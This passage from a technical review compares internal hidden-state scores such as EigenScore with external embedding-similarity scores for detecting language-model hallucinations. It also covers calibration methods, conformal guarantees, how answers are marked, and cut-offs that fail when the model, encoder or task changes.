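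When both similarities are high, the answers are usually the same string or close to it. The identical wrong answers about the Detroit Red Wings have the same external score as the correct answer "electors", as well as the same internal score, so adding the external score doesn't help detect a repeated mistake.

On the Britain question, BERTScore counts "england" against "britain" because a one-word answer gives it little to match. EigenScore accepted the answer, but mainly because the samples repeated, not because their hidden states were similar. The ten samples contained only three different strings, and each of the seven repeats adds an eigenvalue at the floor of 0.001. Together, the repeats contribute −2.10 of the total score of −2.23. With vectors of the same lengths, three strings could not have raised the score above −2.04 even if their hidden states had been at right angles. The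 model would therefore have counted as confident even if the three strings had named three unrelated countries.

The Highway of Heroes question is the reverse. BERTScore can match a token to its counterpart anywhere in the other text, so "ottawa" matches "ottawa" and "toronto" matches "toronto" even though the start and end are swapped. The vectors depend on context, so the match isn't perfect, but the penalty is evidently small. EigenScore flagged the answer, but nine of the ten samples were different strings, which raises EigenScore whatever the strings mean.

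When both similarities are low, the model is usually guessing. When asked for the second book in the Alchemyst series, it gave the title of the first, and its samples gave several different titles. But low similarity does not prove an error. Both similarities were also low for "in the small intestine" as the answer to where the body best absorbs iron. The benchmark marks this as wrong because its reference answer is the duodenum, which is the first part of the small intestine.

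The two scores gave the same classification for seven of the 11 questions. On the other four, EigenScore matched the benchmark's label. Chen and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate their own method, so this isn't a success rate. For one of the four, a question about the motor cortex, both scores were also close to their cut-offs (0.163 against 0.168 for the external score, and −1.69 against −1.74 for EigenScore).

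### A case where the hidden states do matter

Two of those four questions each have exactly five different strings among ten samples, so the number of repeats can't explain why their EigenScores differ.

One question is who said "have you no sense of decency", and EigenScore accepted the answer with a score of −1.85. It flagged the answer to the other, the motor cortex question. In both cases, the largest eigenvalue is 77% of the sum of the eigenvalues. If the ten vectors had equal length and every pair had the same cosine, that share would imply a cosine of about 0.75. The average cosine between samples would probably not have distinguished the two questions.

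The difference is in the smallest eigenvalues above the floor, which are 0.032 and 0.017 for the decency question and 0.174 and 0.128 for the motor cortex question. Several of the decency samples were variants of one name, such as "joe mccarthy" and "joseph mccarthy", and the hidden states probably placed them very close together. The motor cortex samples ("the hand", "the fingers", "arms and legs") were further apart. So the hidden states did reflect which strings were near-duplicates, and the logarithm in EigenScore magnified the effect.

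EigenScore got credit on the decency question because the model's own answer happened to be right, but the verdict wasn't a good one. Half of the samples named somebody other than Joseph Welch, so the external score of 0.391 better reflected their disagreement.

### Which does better on the same answers?

Individual cases can't show which measure is better on average, and the larger comparisons disagree. Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore outperformed SelfCheckGPT in every test of both. With Llama 2 7B, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.786 against 0.724 on CoQA and 0.744 against 0.691 on Natural Questions. The gaps were smaller with Falcon 7B, at 0.808 against 0.767 on CoQA and 0.763 against 0.747 on Natural Questions.

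*OpenHalDet* tested 16 methods on 17 datasets that range from trivia to programming. Every sampling method used the same five extra answers to each question, so differences between those methods don't come from lucky or unlucky samples. The table gives the average AUROC over all the datasets. The last row is SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
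|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.651 | 0.623 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.593 | 0.604 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.692 | 0.653 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.733 |

Here the external measure is clearly better in the two Llama models and slightly worse in the two Qwen models. EigenScore never does better than plain word overlap, which uses no vectors.

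*OpenHalDet* may have put EigenScore at a disadvantage by computing it from averaged last-layer states instead of the last token's middle-layer state. Chen and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1.0, drew ten answers instead of five in most experiments, and clipped extreme activations. Any of these differences could explain part of the reversal.

Results also differed between tasks, which the averages don't show. On programming, EigenScore did better than the external measure in three of the four models. In Llama 3.2 3B, for example, it scored 0.774 against 0.683. The external vectors came from RoBERTa, a text encoder trained mostly on ordinary prose, so they may not reliably capture whether two programs do the same thing. On summaries, the external measure did better in all four models, and EigenScore scored between 0.501 and 0.545, little better than guessing.

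A higher score for an internal measure than for an external one does not necessarily mean that the hidden states contain information missing from the text. In mathematics, with Qwen3-14B, EigenScore scored 0.820 and BERTScore, the external measure, scored 0.664, but word overlap scored 0.824. The signal EigenScore picked up was therefore also present in the words, and BERTScore missed it.

All of these figures are also somewhat inflated, because *OpenHalDet* uses the test set to choose the direction of each score. None of its reported AUROCs is below 0.50. A score that ranks answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.36, is reported as 0.64, but a user without labelled answers would not know to flip it. This matters for EigenScore, which ranked answers backwards in several models when Wang and colleagues tested it on mathematics. The procedure also raises the AUROCs of useless scores above 0.50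 on small datasets, and one of the programming sets has only 33 test questions.

SAPLMA's results in the table are the strongest evidence that hidden states contain more information than the agreement scores extract. Its AUROC was at least 0.09 higher than EigenScore's in every model, and it needs only one answer per question. But unlike the agreement scores, SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers from each dataset. Showing that its advantage comes from the hidden states would require training the same classifier on external embeddings of the same answers, preferably with the question included. *OpenHalDet* does not include such a classifier.

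### The vectors or the formula?

EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT use vectors from different models. EigenScore uses a log-determinant to measure how much the samples differ from one another, while SelfCheckGPT compares one particular answer with the samples and averages the best matches. Chen and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over SelfCheckGPT to the hidden states, the determinant and the clipping, but their comparison changes all of these at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

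The table shows which combinations of vectors and formula the experiments cover.

| | Average or best-match similarity | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | No result in these comparisons | EigenScore |
| External vectors | SEU, SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | Semantic Volume |

SEU and Semantic Volume both use sentence embeddings, so comparing them across the bottom row could show the effect of changing the formula. A comparison down the right-hand column could nearly isolate the effect of changing the vectors. *OpenHalDet* runs neither SEU nor Semantic Volume, and implements only the internal version of EigenScore. Sun and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by scoring answers against retrieved documents with both hidden states and sentence embeddings, but one version compared tokens and the other compared chunks of text.

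A clean experiment would not be difficult. It would compute both hidden states and external embeddings for one set of sampled answers, centre both in the same way, scale every vector to length 1, and apply both formulas to each. The four AUROCs would show how much the choice of representation and the choice of formula matter. Without centring, anisotropy could make the hidden states look worse than they are, and without scaling, EigenScore's dependence on vector length would affect only part of the comparison. It would also help to include the number of distinct strings among the answers as a baseline, since that alone may explain much of how either formula performs on short answers.

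Bouchard and Chauhan compare "black-box" with "white-box" scores, but their white-box scores use token probabilities rather than hidden states, so the study doesn't compare internal with external similarities. It does show how an external cosine compares with other ways of comparing the same texts. They took 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and drew 15 extra answers to each from GPT-3.5 and from Gemini 1.0 Pro. They then measured the cosine c between the original answer and each extra one, rescaled it to (1 + c)/2, and averaged the results.

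The cosine did well on multiple-choice science questions and poorly on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things. This is possibly because sampled answers to a multiple-choice question either pick the same option or don't, while two wrong names on PopQA can have similar vectors because they name the same kind of thing. On every dataset, the agreement score with the highest F1 for Gemini used an entailment classifier instead of a cosine. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted.

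The best score based on token probabilities from a single answer was within 0.03 of the best agreement score on four of the six datasets, but trailed by 0.07 on school mathematics and on PopQA. Bouchard and Chauhan also combined the scores in a weighted average, with weights tuned on graded answers. If the two kinds of score contained very different information, the combination should have been much better than either. Its F1 was higher than that of the best single score only on school mathematics, by 0.62 to 0.58. The comparison slightly favors the single score, because the best one is known only in hindsight, but it suggests that a model's own probabilities and the agreement between its samples contain largely the same information.

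### Teaching a model to predict the external embedding

Some methods use both kinds of vector instead of choosing between them. Grewal and colleagues designed a version of SEU that needs only one answer. They call it amortised SEU, because it pays for the external encoder once, during training. The training works like this:

1. An external encoder converts each training text into an embedding e.
2. A small network reads the language model's own representation x of the text and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over a new vector z.
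3. A second small network tries to reconstruct e from a random draw of z.
4. Training adjusts both networks, and in the experiments the language model too, to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(e \mid z)\big]$$

The first term measures how far the Gaussian q is from a standard Gaussian, and it stops the network from making q arbitrarily narrow. The second term is small when the reconstruction is accurate.

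When the trained model answers a new question, the external encoder plays no part. After each token t, the method draws several vectors z from the Gaussian and averages the cosine over all pairs of them, which gives S_t. The raw score is

$$\text{ASEU}_{\text{raw}} = 1 - \operatorname{median}(S_1, \dots, S_T)$$

and the method then adjusts it for the length of the answer. The idea is that a model unsure of what it is about to say will have a wide distribution, so the draws will point in different directions.

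The cosine again brings in the length of a vector. If the Gaussian has a mean of length m and a standard deviation of σ in each of many dimensions D, the cosine between two draws is close to

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + D\sigma^2}$$

With D = 100 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.5 when m is 1 and 0.8 when m is 2. The spread is the same in both cases, but the second looks much more certain. The training loss also measures only how well the model predicts one text's embedding, not whether the answer is correct or how much repeated answers would vary. Whether the width of the Gaussian reflects uncertainty about the answer therefore has to be tested.

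Grewal and colleagues trained three models on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of short questions. In all six combinations of model and test set, the amortised score had a higher AUROC than the length-normalised token probability of the same answer. Its AUROC was usually lower than that of ordinary SEU with five samples, but about equal in Mistral 7B. The hidden states of one answer therefore contain some of the information that an encoder would otherwise extract from several answers.

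The predicted embeddings for "What is the capital of England?" and "What is the biggest city in the UK?" had a cosine of 1.00, and each had a cosine of 0.83 with the embedding for a question about Australia's capital. This is consistent with the embeddings reflecting both the expected answer, London for the first two, and the form of the question, but three pairs are very little evidence.

The median could hide brief drops in S_t in longer answers. If a twenty-token sentence contains one doubtful name and S_t drops for only three tokens, the median hardly changes. The experiments used only short answers, where this matters less.

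Semantic entropy probes similarly learn to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, so they need no sampling after training. *OpenHalDet* includes them but trains them on correctness labels, so its results don't test whether hidden states can predict disagreement between sampled answers.

MICE, introduced by Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) in *MICE for CATs*, compares layers by the text they produce rather than by their hidden states. It converts the states at each layer into words, as if the model had ended there, and measures how similar each layer's text is to the final output. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns these similarities into a confidence score. A coordinate that dominates the hidden states but barely affects the predicted tokens can't inflate this similarity, and a large change in the hidden state's direction doesn't lower it if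 the words stay the same. The method still requires access to every layer, and agreement between a middle layer and the last mainly shows that the computation has settled, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is correct.

### Access and cost

Many users can measure only external similarity, because companies that sell access to closed models usually withhold the hidden states. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Bouchard and Chauhan's version of the GPT-3.5 service did not return them, but every external agreement score worked with both models.

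For an open model, generating extra answers takes the most compute. *OpenHalDet* timed its methods with Llama 3.2 3B on up to 100 questions from each of four datasets, including the time for any extra answers. The five extra answers totaled about 224 tokens per question.

| Method | Extra answers | Time per 100 questions | Scoring time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 4.5 s | 0.06 ms |
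| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 s | 0.8 ms |
| EigenScore | 5 | 434 s | 8 ms |
| Word overlap | 5 | 435 s | 6 ms |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 5 | 444 s | 104 ms |

Chen and colleagues reported that EigenScore was about ten times as efficient as methods that rely on another large model, including SelfCheckGPT. In these timings, its scoring step was nearly 14 times as fast, but the whole procedure took only 2% less time, because almost all the time went on generating the five answers that both methods need. Avoiding the external encoder therefore saves little time. Probes and single-answer methods such as amortised SEU save far more because they avoid the repeated sampling, provided that they have already been trained.

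Among external methods, sentence embeddings require little computation. Comparing ten answers takes ten passes through the encoder, and calculating the cosines then takes almost no time. Checking every pair for entailment in both directions takes up to 90 passes through a classifier. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore advise against entailment and BERTScore when a quick response matters, even though the entailment scores were their most accurate.

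Internal scores also require setup work that such timings don't include. Someone has to choose which layer to read, which tokens to include and whether to average them, and the best choice for one model may be wrong for the next. Choosing properly requires labelled answers, which weakens the claim that a method like EigenScore needs none. It's possible to save all the states and choose later, but this takes far more storage than saving the text. For a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per state, the states for one twenty-token answer take up about 5 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with perhaps a hundred bytes for the answer itself. An external score also depends on the choice of encoder and needs its own threshold, but the same encoder can be kept when the language model changes.

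## How is a cosine turned into a probability that the answer is right?

Turning a cosine into a probability requires a set of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong, to show how often answers with a given cosine are right. A cosine of 0.93 does not by itself mean that an answer has a 93% chance of being right. Unrelated texts have an average cosine of about 0.70 with one encoder and 0.02 with another, so 0.93 can be much less remarkable with one encoder than with another.

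### Fitting a curve to marked answers

The most common choice is a logistic curve, a method known as Platt scaling:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bc)}}$$

Here c is the cosine, and a and b are the two numbers that make the observed marks most probable. For the five answers used earlier to explain AUROC, the best fit is a = −41.5 and b = 45.9.

| Cosine | Was the answer right? | Fitted probability |
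|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 0.94 | Yes | 0.84 |
| 0.92 | No | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | No | 0.08 |

The fitted probabilities average 0.60, which matches the three right answers out of five, whereas the cosines averaged 0.92. A new answer with a cosine of 0.93 would get a probability of 77%. The answers are still in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. (If a high cosine is a sign of a wrong answer, as in the Qwen3 models, b comes out negative and the curve reverses the order.)

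A binned mapping instead gives each answer the share of right answers in its bin. Splitting these five answers at 0.91 gives 2/3 for the upper bin and 1/2 for the lower one. Answers in the same bin are now tied, which can change the AUROC. Here the AUROC falls to 0.58, counting each tie as half. When bins are small, a higher bin can also have a lower share of right answers by chance, which changes the order of the answers. Isotonic regression avoids this by requiring that the share never fall as the cosine rises, but it still produces ties.

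None of these mappings can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same cosine. The same limit applies to image classifiers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly reduced their calibration error but did not make them better at choosing which predictions to reject. Methods that changed how the predictions were ranked did improve those choices.

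### One cosine per layer

Combining several cosines can change the ranking. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, train a classifier on a model's internal states to estimate the probability that its answer is right. The cosine version works as follows:

1. Average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one vector per layer.
2. Compute the cosine between each layer's vector and the final layer's vector.
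3. Add the raw probability of the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.
4. Give these numbers to a random forest, a set of 500 decision trees trained on marked answers. Its output is the probability that the answer is right.

For a model with L layers, the cosine features are

$$x = \left[\cos(\bar h^{(1)}, \bar h^{(L)}),\ \dots,\ \cos(\bar h^{(L-1)}, \bar h^{(L)})\right]$$

A 36-layer model has 35 of these cosines. The random forest learns separately for each layer whether a high cosine means the answer is more or less likely to be right. The method is similar to MICE, which compares the text decoded at each layer, but takes less computation.

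Averaging over tokens makes these cosines depend partly on the answer's length, as in Chain-of-Embedding. The experiments have no length-only baseline to show how much the forest relies on length.

### Why calibration error rewards a constant

A useless constant can have a lower calibration error than a useful estimator. If a model is right half the time, an estimator that gives every right answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25 separates them perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.25. Giving every answer 0.5 yields a calibration error of zero.

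Subramani and colleagues propose a metric called Euro (expected utility renormalized by the oracle), which scores the decisions that the probabilities lead to. Suppose accepting a right answer gains 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 9, and rejecting an answer scores 0. Accepting is worthwhile if p − 9(1 − p) is above zero, so p must be above 0.9. Euro calls this threshold u, and a higher u means a riskier task. If A is the number of right answers accepted and R is the number of wrong answers rejected, then

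$$\text{Euro}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,A + u\,R}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The score ranges from 0, when every decision is wrong, to 1, when every decision is right. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an estimator that always outputs 0.5 accepts every answer at u = 0.3 and scores 0.7. At u = 0.9 it rejects every answer and scores 0.9. The area under the Euro curve is the average score over all values of u. It is 0.75 for the constant estimator, 0.94 for the estimator that outputs 0.75 and 0.25, and 1 for a perfect estimator.

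The area under the curve ranks the three correctly, but even an area of 0.75 can be useless if the probabilities don't score better than a constant prediction. The constant's score depends on how often the model is right.

### What the cosines add

Subramani and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU), calling software tools with the right arguments, and summarising scientific papers in one sentence. The table gives the area under the Euro curve, averaged over the models. The second row is for the raw probability after correction with a smooth curve fitted to marked answers.

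| Estimator | MMLU | Tool calling | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Recalibrated raw probability | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cosine features | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Late-layer activations | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

On tool calling, raw probability scores 0.53 and the cosine features score 0.83, but a constant equal to the model's accuracy on the training set scores 0.777. Most of the gain over raw probability therefore needs no information about the individual answer. Raw probability does worse than the constant because multiplying token probabilities gives long outputs a low probability even when each token is likely. For example, twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%. The constant also has a calibration error of 0.001, compared with 0.03 for the cosine features, so comparing the two on calibration error alone would favour the constant.

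On tool calling, the cosines beat recalibrated raw probability by 0.02 to 0.05 in five of the models and by 0.12 in phi-4, a Microsoft model, so phi-4 accounts for much of the average gain. On summarisation, the cosine features scored the same as recalibrated raw probability, which almost always predicted the average accuracy.

Reducing each layer to one number loses useful information. The late-layer version instead gives the forest the whole averaged state from a single layer, which is thousands of numbers. On tool calling, it scored about 0.09 above the constant, while the cosines scored about 0.05 above it. The late-layer score may be too high because it comes from the best layer in the last third of the network. However, a version that kept ten numbers from every layer, measured along the directions with the most variance, also scored 0.87.

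A cosine measures how far a layer's state is from the final one, but not in which direction, so very different states can have the same cosine. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, a couple of directions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the first 60% of layers. Such directions can dominate the cosine, and ACUTE does not centre or whiten the states to prevent this.

### How many marked answers does it take?

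The forests trained on 50 to 200 marked answers for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, 1,000 for tool calling and 1,992 for summarisation. Subramani and colleagues also tried smaller training sets with Gemma 3 12B on tool calling, drawing 20 random samples of each size. The cosine version beat recalibrated raw probability at every size from 25 to 1,000. The versions that used activations did better with 25 examples than recalibrated raw probability did with 1,000. However, recalibrated raw probability was a weak baseline on this task, barely better than predicting a constant probability.

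Ranking answers usefully takes fewer labels than assigning them accurate probabilities. If 1,000 labeled answers are split into ten bins of 100, each bin's share of right answers has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. A logistic curve needs fewer answers because it has only two numbers to fit, but it can be wrong if the true relationship has another shape.

Calibrating the forest's output again with Platt scaling made little difference. Averaged over seven models, the cosine version's calibration error stayed at 0.035 on tool calling and fell from 0.085 to 0.072 on summarisation.

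### What does a conformal guarantee cover?

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee, rather than to estimate a probability. Like CALM's guarantee for early exit, this guarantee can hold even when the score is useless, so it matters which kind of error the guarantee limits.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, scored each answer by 1 minus its highest cosine with any retrieved document, and chose a cut-off meant to flag at least 95% of hallucinated answers. On HaluEval, whose hallucinations were written by ChatGPT, the cut-off flagged 94.5% of the hallucinations but also 100% of the faithful answers. The hallucinations it missed were therefore closer to their documents than any faithful answer was. Replacing the encoder with a large one from OpenAI gave almost the same result.

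GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge the answers, flagged 67% of the hallucinations and only 7% of the faithful answers. Sinha estimates that an embedding-based method set to catch 67% of the hallucinations would flag about 78% of the faithful answers.

Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy (ACSE), which Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, introduced, limits the opposite error, rejecting right answers:

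1. Sample ten answers, embed them, and group the ones that are close together by cosine.
2. Give each answer partial membership in every group, in proportion to (1 + c)/2, where c is its cosine with the group's average vector.
3. Average the memberships over the ten answers to get a weight for each group. Compute the entropy of the weights and divide it by its maximum, which gives a score u between 0 and 1. If there is only one group, u is 0.
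4. Raise u when the grouping looks fragile, for example because the largest group is small or loose. A factor λ between 1 and 2 multiplies the odds:

$$\hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1 + (\lambda - 1)\,u}$$

5. Take the marked prompts for which the returned answer was right, and find the value of û that a share 1 − α of them do not exceed. Accept a new answer if its û is no higher than this cut-off.

If the new prompts are of the same kind as the marked ones, the guarantee is

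$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{right}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The theorem does not limit the error rate among accepted answers, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are right and α is 0.1. The rule should accept at least 450 of the right answers. If the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, the rule will also accept about 450 of the wrong ones, and about half of the accepted answers will be wrong.

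The measured error rates are much better than this, but the results are hard to reconcile with the rule.

| α | Right answers accepted | All answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.1% | 55.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 75.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.20 | 83.5% | 89.4% | 17.8% |

Raising α lowers the cut-off, so the rule should accept fewer answers of every kind. Here it accepts fewer right answers but many more answers overall. A single cut-off on one score cannot produce both changes, so at least one of these columns must measure something else.

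Like EigenScore and SEU, ACSE misses a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. When this happens, the answers form one group, so u is 0, and û is 0 for any λ.

In the paper's example, nine answers to a question about Australia's capital are Sydney and one is Canberra. The paper gives the groups weights of 0.87 and 0.13, so u is 0.55. The adjustment raises u to 0.62, above the cut-off of 0.58, and the system correctly abstains. But the membership formula produces these weights only if the two cities' embeddings have a cosine of about −0.92, which means they point in almost opposite directions. With a more plausible cosine of 0.5, the weights would be 0.56 and 0.44, and u would be 0.99. In practice, u may mostly indicate whether there is more than one group.

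### When a cosine also decides which answers are right

Karimi and colleagues count an answer as right if its embedding has a high enough cosine with the reference answer's embedding. Their guarantee therefore covers answers that resemble the reference, whether or not they are true. For example, if the reference answer is KRAS G12C, the encoder gives it a cosine of 0.95 with KRAS G12D, and the cut-off is 0.9, then the wrong answer KRAS G12D also counts as right.

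The score also uses embeddings, so it can make the same mistake as the marks. If a model's samples are split between the two mutations, the encoder may put them all in one group, which makes the model look certain. The answer is then marked right, and the evaluation counts a success. If the encoder places a correct paraphrase far from the other answers and from the reference, the paraphrase can look uncertain and be marked wrong, which also counts as a success. ACSE's reported AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA could include successes of both kinds.

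*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how errors in marking answers affect the measured AUROC. Errors unrelated to the score add noise and can pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favour any method. Errors that the marks and the score share push the AUROC systematically up or down.

They also compared seven ways of marking answers against human judgements of 450 answers. Marks based on Sentence-BERT cosines depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied from task to task. With a badly chosen cut-off, nearly every answer could get the same mark. They showed that the shared error came from answer length. The number of tokens or characters in an answer was a competitive predictor of correctness when the marks came from word overlap or embeddings, but the worst predictor when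 another language model did the marking.

The way answers are marked can also change which method looks best. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) marked the same answers to Natural Questions twice, once by word overlap with the reference answer and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives the AUROC of two scores under each kind of marking.

| Model | Score | Marked by word overlap | Marked by GPT-4o mini |
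|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Mistral 7B | EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Mistral 7B | Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

In both models, EigenScore came out ahead when answers were graded by word overlap and behind when they were graded by the judge. The judge makes mistakes too, but it agreed with human annotators much more closely than word overlap did.

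The ACUTE summaries show how much a probability of being right can depend on the definition of "right". Subramani and colleagues counted a summary as correct if its word overlap with the reference was at least 0.3, which made about 22% of summaries correct. The share would have been 60% with a cut-off of 0.2 and 6% with a cut-off of 0.4. With Gemma 3 12B, raising the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the Euro area for raw probability from 0.30 to 0.86, although the summaries and their probabilities did not change.

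### Why a cut-off fails somewhere else

A cut-off or fitted curve applies only to the system that produced the marked answers. Changing the model, layer or encoder changes the typical cosine, so the old cut-off no longer corresponds to the same probability that an answer is right.

ACSE seems to be an exception. Its AUROC stayed between 0.855 and 0.860 with four different encoders, one of them from the E5 family. This is surprising because ACSE by default groups answers with an average cosine above 0.65, and random texts average about 0.70 with E5-large. If the E5 encoder in this test behaves similarly, nearly all answers should end up in one group. The grouping rule also strongly affects the AUROC, which fell from 0.83 to 0.65 in the paper's own tests when the required cosine was lowered from 0.65 to 0.30.

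A change of task can make the probabilities wrong even when the model, layer and encoder stay the same. Suppose the curve from the five answers is accurate for questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, and the model then faces harder questions that it gets right only 30% of the time. If the cosines of right answers are distributed as before, and those of wrong answers are too, the odds of being right fall by a factor of 3.5 at every cosine. An answer with a cosine of 0.93 now has a 48% chance of being right instead of 77%. Lowering a in the formula fixes this, but someone has to mark enough new answers to estimate the new accuracy.

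The cosines themselves usually change as well. Sinha's main detector, which averages the cosine score with two others, had a cut-off of 0.474 on artificial errors made by swapping answers between questions. On HaluEval, the cut-off that caught about 95% of hallucinations was 0.060. Hallucinations there scored 0.332 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.474 would catch only about one in six.

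Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) measured this for 19 methods in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They used 500 marked answers to choose cut-offs meant to flag a given share of wrong answers, then checked what share of the wrong answers the cut-offs flagged among 1,000 other answers. They repeated this for every target from 0% to 100% and averaged the gaps between the target and actual shares. Flagging everything would give an average gap of 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA.

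| Score | Cut-offs from TriviaQA | Cut-offs from Natural Questions | Cut-offs from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

EigenScore had the largest gap of all 19 methods on TriviaQA when the cut-offs came from GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Its gap was almost as large, at 0.275, on GSM8K with cut-offs from TriviaQA. One likely reason is that EigenScore is sensitive to exact repeats. Short trivia answers often repeat word for word, but worked solutions rarely do, so a normal score for one task is extreme for the other.

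A new setting can also make the ranking worse, and adjusting the curve can't fix that. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that its image classifiers became worse at choosing which predictions to reject as new data moved further from the training data. One of its tests used cancer images from a different hospital system.
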